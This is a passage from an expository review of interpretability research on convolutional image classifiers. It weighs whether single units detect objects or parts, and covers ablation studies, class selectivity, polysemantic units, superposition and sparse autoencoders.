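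Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the pictures above this last unit's best threshold were not Monarchs, and that the share of wrong detections was at least 96% for every unit. They call this share the false-alarm rate, but as they define that rate, it cannot exceed about 9% when informedness is 0.91. With 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, the share of wrong detections for this unit should also be at most about 98%, slightly lower than they report. Their point that most detections at this threshold are wrong still holds.

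The choice of threshold matters because it was made to maximise informedness, which gives no special weight to precision. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and more misses. Gale and colleagues suggest that one might reasonably call a unit a detector if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Testing this means looking for a threshold at which precision and recall both exceed 50%. Such a threshold could exist even if the unit has a high share of false alarms at the threshold that maximises informedness.

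They also generated artificial pictures that strongly activate a unit and asked people whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the participants said yes for 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer, 3.1% of those in fc6 and 59.3% of the output units, which are each trained to identify one class. Participants had to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the experiment could miss units that respond to a texture such as fur.

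*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) found some perfectly selective units in small networks trained on artificial data, but very few when the output had one unit per class, as in an ImageNet classifier.

### Bus units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

Gale and colleagues examined units in networks newer than AlexNet that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. There were seven in a VGG-16 trained on scenes, 17 in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes and 25 in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The test used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses.

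| Network | Bus units | Buses among the 100 strongest pictures, worst unit | Buses among the 100 strongest pictures, best unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 7 | 8 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 17 | 0 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0 | 58 |

Even the best units had at least 42 pictures without a bus label among their top 100. But only 0.3% of randomly chosen pictures would be of buses, so 53 or 58 out of 100 is a strong preference. The best VGG-16 unit had a mean activation of 158 for buses and 15 for everything else. Some of its apparent errors may also be pictures that contain a bus, since each ImageNet picture has only one label. For example, a photograph labeled "parking meter" would count as a false alarm even if there were a bus behind the meter.

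Gale and colleagues conclude that convolutional classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their evidence is broad for AlexNet but comes from only one kind of object for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

The dispute is also partly about the word "detector", so both groups could accept each other's measurements and still disagree about what to call the units. Bau and colleagues presented their airplane unit as an object detector partly because of its balanced accuracy of 85.6%, equivalent to an informedness of 2 × 0.856 − 1, or 0.71. The best Monarch unit, which Gale and colleagues do not consider a detector, did better. If the airplane unit is equally accurate on airplanes and on everything else, only about 1% of its detections would be airplanes in a collection where two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes.

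### Detecting a class and detecting a part

A bag of visual words can classify images using units that detect parts, even if no unit identifies a class, and many parts occur in several classes. Suppose 50 pictures in a collection of 1,000 show bicycles, and a unit responds to every visible wheel and nothing else. Wheels are visible in 200 pictures, including 45 of the bicycle pictures. The table shows how well this hypothetical unit detects wheels and how well it detects bicycles.

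| Score | As a bicycle detector | As a wheel detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 45 | 200 |
| Misses | 5 | 0 |
| False alarms | 155 | 0 |
| Precision | 22.5% | 100% |
| Recall | 90% | 100% |
| Informedness | 0.74 | 1 |

A flawless part detector would therefore score much like the units in AlexNet, with fairly high informedness for a class and many false alarms. A unit can also have low recall because it detects a feature that only some members of the class show. A unit that responds to only one type of lamp, like those in the scene network of Zhou and colleagues, can't find most lamps by itself. A unit that detects the pattern on a Monarch's open wings would miss Monarchs with closed wings.

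Some units behave like shared part detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that units good at finding car wheels were also good at finding bicycle wheels. Bau and colleagues found that, in their VGG-16, units that mattered to many classes matched named concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none.

So the failure of single units to identify whole classes doesn't refute the bag-of-words reading. It doesn't support it either, because a unit that detects butterflies poorly may also detect wings poorly. Gale and colleagues suggest that the units they studied respond to unknown features weakly correlated with a class, and those features may not be parts that anyone could name.

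The reply also works less well for networks trained on scenes. The parts of a scene are objects, so a bag of words for street scenes would need good bus detectors, and the weak results for the VGG-16 bus units count against that account. However, about 95% of the AlexNet units that Gale and colleagues sampled were in fully connected layers, whereas the claim by Zhou and colleagues in 2015 was about units in the last convolutional layer of a network that has no fully connected layers.

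### How to test for part detectors

A proper test would label each picture by the parts visible in it and score the unit on all pictures, including those without the part. The choice of score also matters. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 scores by taking a concept that described a unit well and randomly deleting half of its labels, or randomly adding as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A useful score should fall in both cases.

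Rating only the top pictures fails when there are extra labels, because the top pictures keep their correct ones. Informedness fails when labels are missing. If half the labels for a rare part disappear, the unit still responds to all the pictures that remain labelled, so recall stays the same. The newly unlabelled pictures become false alarms, which cuts precision by half but hardly changes the false-alarm rate, because there are so many other pictures without the label.

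Average precision passed both tests, as did correlation, intersection over union and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the terms "precision" and "recall" because they ask how well a name predicts a unit's activation. On units whose function they already knew, such as output units, correlation best distinguished correct names from wrong ones.

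This helps explain why the names that Zaigrajew and colleagues found for ResNet-50's units did so well on one score and so badly on the other. Suppose a picture of the named concept activates a unit more strongly than 97% of other pictures do. In a collection of 100,000, the remaining 3% would be 3,000 pictures, which could easily outnumber the pictures that show the concept.

Even a good score can't distinguish a wheel unit from a bicycle unit if nearly all the wheels in the collection are on bicycles. To separate the two, one can compare pictures within a single class $c$,

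$$P(a > t \mid \text{wheel visible},\, c) - P(a > t \mid \text{no wheel visible},\, c),$$

where $a$ is the unit's activation and $t$ the threshold. A wheel detector should have a large difference for bicycles, cars and buses alike. A unit that responds to bicycles as a whole should have a difference near zero for bicycles, as long as the pictures without a visible wheel still show the rest of the bicycle clearly.

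The part-detection test by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues comes closest to this, but it tested each part only on objects of the relevant class, so a car-wheel unit was not penalized for responding to cows' legs. Most single units scored poorly even with this advantage.

Combining units helped only when the genetic algorithm chose units that complemented each other. Groups of the same size made from the best individual units had a mean average precision of 18.8%, no better than the best single units. The units in these groups often responded to the same view of a part, so combining them added false alarms without finding many more instances.

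## Switching units off

We can't tell how much a unit affects the network's decisions just from how well it detects a nameable part. Researchers measure that effect by switching units off and checking how much worse the network performs, a procedure called ablation. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this by setting feature maps to zero in a network with only 20 classes, and later studies used networks with hundreds of classes.

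### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether the units that respond mainly to one class are also the most important ones. They used the class selectivity index, which Gale and colleagues later applied to AlexNet. The index is the difference between a unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and its mean activation for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. It is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one. A unit that is twice as active for its top class as for the rest scores 1/3.

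Part detectors usually have a high index too. Suppose a unit detects wheels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and its mean activation is 10 for cars, 10 for trucks and 0 for the other eight classes. If cars count as its favourite class, its mean activation for the other nine is 10/9, or about 1.1, and the index is (10 − 1.1)/(10 + 1.1), or about 0.8. A part detector would have a low index only if the part were common in many classes.

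Morcos and colleagues tested a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time and recorded how much the network's loss, the error that training minimises, increased on test pictures. In the CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. In the digit network, the correlation was 0.095. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective units increased the loss no more than removing others.

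The negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance came mostly from the early layers. Pooling the layers can also produce a negative correlation by itself, because units become more selective with depth while removing them does the most damage in early layers. In later layers, selectivity did not predict importance, and this result matters most for the bag-of-words claim, which concerns the last convolutional layer.

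Morcos and colleagues also compared 200 networks with the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to removals and their units less selective. The researchers suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network may be misleading. They add that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, so their results may not apply to units that detect a feature.

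### Losses in single classes

Removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and measured the accuracy of each class separately. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

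Each class has 200 test pictures, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the 365 class accuracies. A class that loses 23 points lowers the average by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. The table shows the same calculation for the bed unit and a unit that responds to waterfalls.

| Unit removed | Class | Loss in the class | Pictures lost, out of 200 | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
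| Beds | Youth hostel | 23 points | 46 | 0.06 points |
| Beds | Bedroom | 15 points | 30 | 0.04 points |
| Waterfalls | Waterfall | 50 points | 100 | 0.14 points |

The drop of 0.2 points after removing the bed unit corresponds to 0.2 × 365 = 73 points summed over all classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these. The other 363 classes lose about a tenth of a point each on average, and some improve slightly.

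Many other units are like the bed unit. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. The affected classes usually fit what the unit responds to. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to signs on a white background mainly affected ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Lettering on a white surface is a local pattern typical of all three, much like a visual word.

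Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less than others for overall accuracy, but they also found that removing a more selective unit does more damage to the class most affected. This is compatible with the results of Morcos and colleagues, who measured only the overall loss of accuracy.

To see how much a class depends on a group of units, Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time from a layer of 256, each time choosing the one that lowered the class's accuracy most. Average accuracy started at about 50%. It fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and by over 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

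### Choosing the worst-hit class

Reporting only the class with the largest loss exaggerates the effect of a removal, because some class will do badly by chance. Suppose removing a unit changes 5% of the network's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, at random and equally often in each direction. A class with 200 pictures then has about ten changes, and the net change in correct answers has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2 pictures, or 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. The worst of 365 classes would typically lose about three standard deviations, or 5 points, even though the unit has nothing to do with that class.

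The losses for youth hostels and waterfalls are far too large for this explanation. ImageNet, however, has 1,000 classes with only 50 validation pictures each, and the same calculation gives a loss of about 10 points for the worst class, so a 10-point loss there would be weak evidence that a unit is specialised.

Zhou and colleagues ran a control that deals with much of this problem. They rotated the layer at random, as in Network Dissection, erased one of the resulting mixtures of units and rotated the layer back. They then looked for the worst-hit class as before. Erasing a real unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than erasing a random mixture did, in AlexNet and in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

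They also tried to predict which class would be most affected by removing a given unit. They trained a simple classifier on three copies of the scene-trained AlexNet, using how well each unit matched a list of labelled concepts, and tested it on two others. It picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of the units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. The labels given to units are therefore quite informative about what the units do, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

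The results for groups of five and ten units are less reliable, because Zhou and colleagues seem to have used the same pictures to choose the units and to measure the loss. Removing random units as a comparison does not control for this.

### Keeping only twenty units

Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking units on training pictures and measuring the loss of accuracy on separate ones. They used the same scene-trained VGG-16 whose 512 late units they had compared with labelled concepts. For each class, they measured balanced accuracy at telling that class from all others, such as ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

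The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. The researchers then removed the 20 most important units, and in a separate test kept only those 20.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
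| All but the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results for ski resorts were typical. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those units lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. This is the strongest evidence so far that a convolutional network relies on a few units for each class. For ski resorts at least, the most important units match what people would call the parts of the scene.

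The two-way score makes the second result look better than it is. Most of the 364 other scenes look nothing like a ski resort, so a network can do well on this test by separating snowy mountains from kitchens and car parks. The network may no longer be able to distinguish a ski resort from a snowfield or a mountain village, which the original task requires.

Removing 20 units reduces a class's accuracy to near chance, but most of the evidence for that class may still come from other units, because the label goes to the class with the highest logit. Suppose a picture has a logit of 20 for "ski resort" and 18 for "snowfield". Removing units that supply 3 of the 20 points changes the label to "snowfield", although 85% of the evidence for "ski resort" remains.

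This could help explain why the result differs from that of Wong and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 did almost as well with the units outside each class's top ten as with the top ten. Wong and colleagues cut the weaker or stronger weights for all classes at once, so every class lost evidence, whereas Bau and colleagues removed the units that mattered most to one class and barely affected the competing classes. The networks and tasks also differ.

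Bau and colleagues found further support in adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to a picture so that a network mislabels it. One attack made the network label a picture of a ski resort "bedroom". It weakened the responses of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those of units for beds, heads and sofas, none of which were in the picture. Over 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one. The attack method is designed to change the final label, not to target these units, so the result is fairly independent evidence that they matter.

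### Training networks without selective units

Ablation shows what a finished network depends on, but the network might have learned to do without selective units if training had discouraged them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_c$ is the correct label and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. Training discourages selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and encourages it when $\alpha$ is positive.

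They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Without the extra term, mean selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. With $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network, and it fell below that level only when selectivity was about 0.10 or less. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest strength tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy was about 25%.

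The pattern was similar in two networks trained on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-20 was as accurate as before when selectivity fell to 40% of its normal value, and lost about two percentage points of accuracy when selectivity fell to 5%. A VGG-16 lost half a percentage point when selectivity fell to 20%.

Although the index measures selectivity for classes, these results are also evidence about part detectors. A unit with an index of 0.12 is only 1.27 times as active for the class that activates it most as for the others. A unit that responded only to dog faces would have a far higher index. A network in which most units have such a low index can therefore have only a few detectors for parts typical of particular classes, yet it classifies just as well. But as with BagNets, the success of a different kind of network does not show how ordinary networks do the task.

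The selectivity could have moved from single units to combinations of units instead of disappearing. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. In most layers, these also became less selective as $\alpha$ became more negative. In the last two convolutional layers, however, they stayed about as selective as in an ordinary network, so those layers still had class information, but it was distributed across units.

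### Selective units early in training

It is odd that networks learn selective units if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50s over 90 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training images). Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It fell again over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, but remained high in the last group of layers.

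The researchers tested when these units mattered by removing them cumulatively, starting with the most selective, and comparing the effect with that of removing units in random order. In the early and middle layers of a fully trained network, removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones. In the last group of layers it did more damage, and this was true throughout training.

That last result differs from that of Morcos and colleagues, who reported no relationship in the late layers between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. However, they removed units one at a time rather than cumulatively. If several late units carry the same information, removing one does little damage, but removing them all does a lot. The cumulative test therefore seems more informative for a claim about the last convolutional layer.

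Ranadive and colleagues then used the method of Leavitt and Morcos to suppress selectivity in the early and middle layers, at a strength of $\alpha = -20$. Doing this from the start lowered the network's accuracy throughout training, but starting after the first epoch or later left accuracy almost normal. Encouraging selectivity in the first epochs did not help. They suggest that the early layers first learn crude shortcuts to the classes, which later layers use and then stop relying on. The experiments show that the first epoch is critical, but the shortcut explanation is still speculative.

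### Redundancy and unnatural activations

A network may rely on what a unit detects and still perform almost as well without that unit, because other units may detect the same thing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports this kind of redundancy in a small digit-reading network, where removing two units together reduced performance by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Removing single units is therefore likely to underestimate how much a network depends on a kind of part, especially when many units detect the same thing, as the 15 dog units in AlexNet do.

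Meyes and colleagues also removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer of a VGG-19 and retrained the layers after it. Most of the lost accuracy came back within one round of training. The remaining filters evidently carried enough information for the task, but the later layers had to be retrained to make up for the loss.

A large loss can also mislead, because removing a unit puts the layer in a state that may never occur with a real picture. Later layers may respond badly to the unusual combination of activations rather than to the missing information. The damage also depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues used zero because replacing the activation with the unit's average did more damage on CIFAR-10.

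Zero is not a neutral value either, if a unit's inactivity carries information. *What is Missing?* (2026) tested this by pasting in the patches that activated a unit least and comparing their effect with that of random patches. The choice of patch significantly changed the activation of all 512 final-layer units in VGG-19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. Most of these units therefore respond partly to the absence of certain patterns, though the test counts even small effects. Setting such a unit to zero removes the evidence for a wanted pattern and may also signal to later layers that an unwanted one is present.

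In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) introduced a control for the size of the disturbance. They removed whole blocks of layers by replacing each block's output with its average. For comparison, they added a disturbance of the same size but with its channels shuffled, so it was unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision, a network that combines convolution with two newer kinds of layer, the two did almost equal damage. In DeiT-Small, a transformer, removing blocks did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled disturbance.

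Zhou and colleagues erased random mixtures of units, the closest equivalent for single units, but erasing a mixture may not disturb a layer as much as erasing a unit does. Erasing a unit reduced accuracy on related classes, such as bedrooms for the bed unit, which is better evidence that the unit's content mattered.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposes a more demanding test. If a network needs a unit for a feature, removing the unit should lower accuracy on pictures that contain the feature, and removing more selective units should lower it more. The test then compares this drop in accuracy with the drop from erasing a combination of units that represents the same feature. For the bed unit, this would mean separating bedroom pictures with a visible bed from those without one, which the class averages of Zhou and colleagues do not do.

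### Removals in newer studies

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent test on a convolutional network in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, removing groups of units instead of single ones. They estimated how much each unit of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the top logit for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then trained a second network to describe these contributions as combinations of a few recurring groups of units, which they call modes. For each of the 1,000 classes, they found the mode most closely associated with the class and either removed that mode's leading units or kept only those units.

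Removing the 2% of a layer's units selected for black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those units left a network that could recognise little besides black widows. Groups of units chosen by contribution worked better than groups chosen by activation. The modes were also more closely associated with classes than single units were.

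A ResNet-50 therefore seems to depend on small groups of units for each class, as the scene-trained VGG-16 does. Melander and colleagues appear to have used the same validation images to find the groups and to test them, which may somewhat exaggerate the effects. The units in these groups are also not necessarily part detectors. Switching units off had less effect in ViT-B, a standard transformer, although the researchers think a better way of summing over its patches might change this.

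The evidence for ConvNeXt is only indirect. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) reports a pilot study on 100 ImageNet classes that removed units in different orders and tracked accuracy. In all three training runs, the best ranking based on local measures preserved accuracy better than the best ranking based on how much each unit reveals about the class. Evidently, a unit can reveal a lot about the class and still be removed with little loss of accuracy, presumably because other units carry the same information.

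Kousar and Zia also found strong redundancy in their newer networks. Removing all the blocks of one type from a MambaVision network lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing them separately. Shuffled disturbances of the same size compounded far less, so the blocks had been compensating for each other's missing content.

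## Tracing weights and finding features spread over many units

Networks may represent parts such as wheels and muzzles across groups of units, as ResNet-50 does with classes. If so, researchers who tested units one at a time would have missed many part detectors.

### Combinations against the best single unit

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this with the labelled pictures from Network Dissection, mainly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 682 concepts, they compared the best single unit in a layer with a weighted combination of all its units. A unit counts as active wherever its activation is among its top 0.5%. The combination assigns a position $(x,y)$ to the concept if

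$$\sum_k w_k \,\big[a_k(x,y) > T_k\big] > 0,$$

where $T_k$ is the threshold of unit $k$ and the bracket is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Active units with positive weights count for the concept, and those with negative weights count against it. In another task, a classifier had to decide from the averaged feature maps whether a picture contained the concept at all. The researchers chose the units and fitted the weights on one set of pictures and measured performance on another.

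On average, combinations of units did better than single units at both outlining and classifying concepts. In networks trained with labels, including VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, they scored two to four times as high, presumably at outlining, since accuracy on a yes-or-no task cannot rise that much. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination at least matched the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts in outlining and 88.1% in classification. Most failures seem to come from too little training data. Of the 133 concepts that the combination classified worse in that layer, 103 had at most 20 training examples.

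A combination of units can match the best single unit by giving all the others a weight of zero, so some advantage is expected. The size of the advantage and the number of units needed are still informative. Outlining worked best with about eight units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification needed about 50 units for most kinds of concept, similar to the counts Agrawal and colleagues obtained for whole classes.

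The best single unit for "dog" or "train" also missed the object completely in many pictures, because its activation never reached the threshold. The outlining score covers only pictures that contain the concept, so it does not penalise responses to other things in pictures without it.

Some units contributed to several concepts. Unit 66, for example, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it is a good visual word for "farm animal" but a poor one for "sheep". Individual units were still relevant to the combinations, since a unit's own score was significantly correlated with its weight in the combination for 82% of concepts in the last convolutional layer.

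Fong and Vedaldi also compared the lists of weights for different concepts. In the classification task, the list for "dog" was most similar to those for "muzzle" and "paw". This would be consistent with a network that recognises dogs by their parts, but pictures with a muzzle nearly always show the rest of the animal too, so a classifier for muzzles may have learned to detect dogs.

### Visual words made from activation patterns

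Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, found combinations of units without labels. They took pictures of one kind of vehicle, recorded the activations of all 512 units in VGG-16's fourth pooling layer at sampled positions, and clustered the resulting vectors with k-means. They call each cluster a "visual concept". Csurka and colleagues made visual words the same way, but from SIFT descriptors instead of a network's activations.

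They used each cluster as a part detector by measuring how close the activations at a position were to the cluster's centre. They compared the best cluster for each part with the best single unit, using about 10,000 pictures with newly labelled parts. The table gives mean average precision.

| Vehicle | Best single unit | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Aeroplane | 0.28 | 0.37 |
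| Bicycle | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Motorbike | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Train | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The clusters did better than the single units, although there were fewer clusters to choose from, between 176 and 257 for each vehicle. But they had the advantage of coming only from pictures of that vehicle, whereas VGG-16's units are used to recognize 1,000 classes. By the researchers' rough count, the patches looked alike for about 70% of the clusters but only about 30% of the single units.

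The proportions between activations mattered more than their overall strength. Before clustering, Wang and colleagues divided each vector of activations by its length, which keeps only the proportions. Without this step, mean average precision on a smaller set of car parts fell from 0.48 to 0.35, below the 0.38 that single units scored.

The clusters match named parts only loosely. Most responded to one to three similar-looking parts, such as a car's side and front windows, and several clusters often covered different regions of the same part. Others responded to sky behind aeroplanes or to railway tracks. The clusters resemble the vocabulary of a BagNet, which also mixes parts with background.

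In *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann then built an explicit bag of visual words. They cut out the regions of a picture that strongly activated a VGG-19, clustered their activation patterns, and counted how often each cluster occurred. Adding this histogram to the network's own final features reduced classification errors by 42.5% on average across two datasets, one with six street-related classes and one with 196 car models. This suggests that VGG-19 was not already classifying pictures by such counts, because adding them should then have helped much less.

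### Units that respond to unrelated things

A unit for animal torsos detects one thing that several classes share. Other units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle feature that all three share.

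Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a unit in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To check whether it detected two separate features, they calculated how much each unit in the preceding layer contributed to its response to each class. If the unit detected one shared feature, the two lists of contributions should be alike. Their similarity was 0.47 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions, just under the researchers' cutoff of 0.5.

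They then replaced the unit with two new ones. One left out the inputs that mattered mainly for cauliflowers, and the other left out those that mattered mainly for clocks. A third unit corrected for inputs counted twice, so the network's output stayed the same. The researchers did this for every unit in the layer that met their criterion and tested the results on new pictures. On pictures of its own class, a new unit's activation averaged 114% or 125% of the original unit's, compared with −9% or −21% on pictures of the other class. The two responses depend on largely separate inputs. But the method starts from a pair of class labels, so each new unit could still have other meanings.

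### Why a layer might hold more features than units

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activation over several units. A toy layer with four units can store six features this way:

| Feature | Active units |
|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 and 2 |
| Ear | 1 and 3 |
| Petal | 1 and 4 |
| Brick | 2 and 3 |
| Beak | 2 and 4 |
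| Window | 3 and 4 |

Suppose that a feature sets both of its units to 1, and the next layer detects it by adding those two activations, subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with zero. A wheel alone activates units 1 and 2. The wheel detector then outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the ear detector outputs 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the other detectors also output zero. The next layer therefore detects only the wheel, even though every unit in the toy layer responds to three unrelated features.

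The scheme fails if a wheel and a window occur at the same position, because all four units are then active and all six detectors respond. It works only if few features occur together, which is why *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) describes sparse inputs, each with only a few of the possible features, as the usual explanation for its success.

In general, a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions between the activations of a layer's units. A layer with $n$ units can have only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Features along almost perpendicular directions interfere only slightly.

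A layer can have polysemantic units without representing more features than it has units. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that units also have several meanings if the features are merely rotated relative to the units. A layer with 256 units and 256 features could look polysemantic from rotation alone.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to find these directions. For a convolutional network, the procedure goes as follows.

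1. Run many pictures through the trained network and record the activations of all units in one layer at sampled positions. Each position gives one list of numbers, $x$.
2. An encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f_i$, often several times as long as $x$.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one direction $d_i$ for each feature, multiplied by the feature's activation: $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant list.
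4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

This loss follows the form in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025). The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activations, so the autoencoder represents each position with few features. A larger $\lambda$ makes the description sparser but usually less accurate. In the toy layer, a good autoencoder would learn six directions and represent a wheel with one active feature instead of two active units.

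Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this to five early layers of InceptionV1, using two to eight times as many features as units. Earlier researchers had found units that respond to curves, each at a different angle, but some angles had no unit. The autoencoder found features for several of the missing angles. Gorton tested these features on artificial curves of many angles and radii, and looked at photographs that activated them at ten different levels instead of only the strongest.

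One unit had puzzled those earlier researchers because it responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a larger $\lambda$. The maximum activation of the two-curve feature fell, while those of the single-curve features rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the vocabulary depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses.

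Gorton presents these cases as examples, not a systematic survey. Curves are also closer to "visual letters" than to words such as "dog face". Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied five later layers with autoencoders that keep only the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, which replaces the penalty in the loss. The features included colours, animal body parts and particular kinds of dog, though these too are selected examples. The method also works with newer architectures. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the final feature stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft.

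### Directions as visual words

If a network ends in global average pooling and a linear classifier, its last step is a linear bag whether the words are units or directions. Let $e(x,y)$ be the part of the activations at position $(x,y)$ that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Substituting the decoder's sum into the formula for the logit gives

$$S_c = \text{constant} + \sum_i (w^c \cdot d_i) \sum_{x,y} f_i(x,y) + \sum_{x,y} w^c \cdot e(x,y),$$

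where $w^c$ is the list of the classifier's weights for class $c$. Each feature contributes its total activation times a fixed weight, $w^c \cdot d_i$, exactly as a unit did before. If the error is small, one can replace "each word is a unit" with "each word is a direction" and keep the rest of the bag-of-words account.

The most detailed comparison of these directions with units as visual words is *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), which used the transformer DINOv2. The researchers chose the one concept that best described each unit or feature and measured how well the presence of this concept predicted the activation on new pictures. They also replaced the layer's activations with each method's reconstruction and measured the accuracy that remained. Their own method, also called DUNE, extends the splitting procedure of Hesse and colleagues and needs no class labels.

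| Description of the layer | Correlation with best concept | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.10 | 84.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, strongest features only | 0.27 | 82.2% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 81.3% |
| DUNE | 0.34 | 84.3% |

Separating the features more than triples the correlation in the best cases. Even then, one concept accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in a typical feature's activation. The vocabulary also changes somewhat each time researchers train an autoencoder on the same data. Directions from the archetypal version, which was designed to be stable, averaged 87% similarity between runs, and those from the other autoencoders were less similar.

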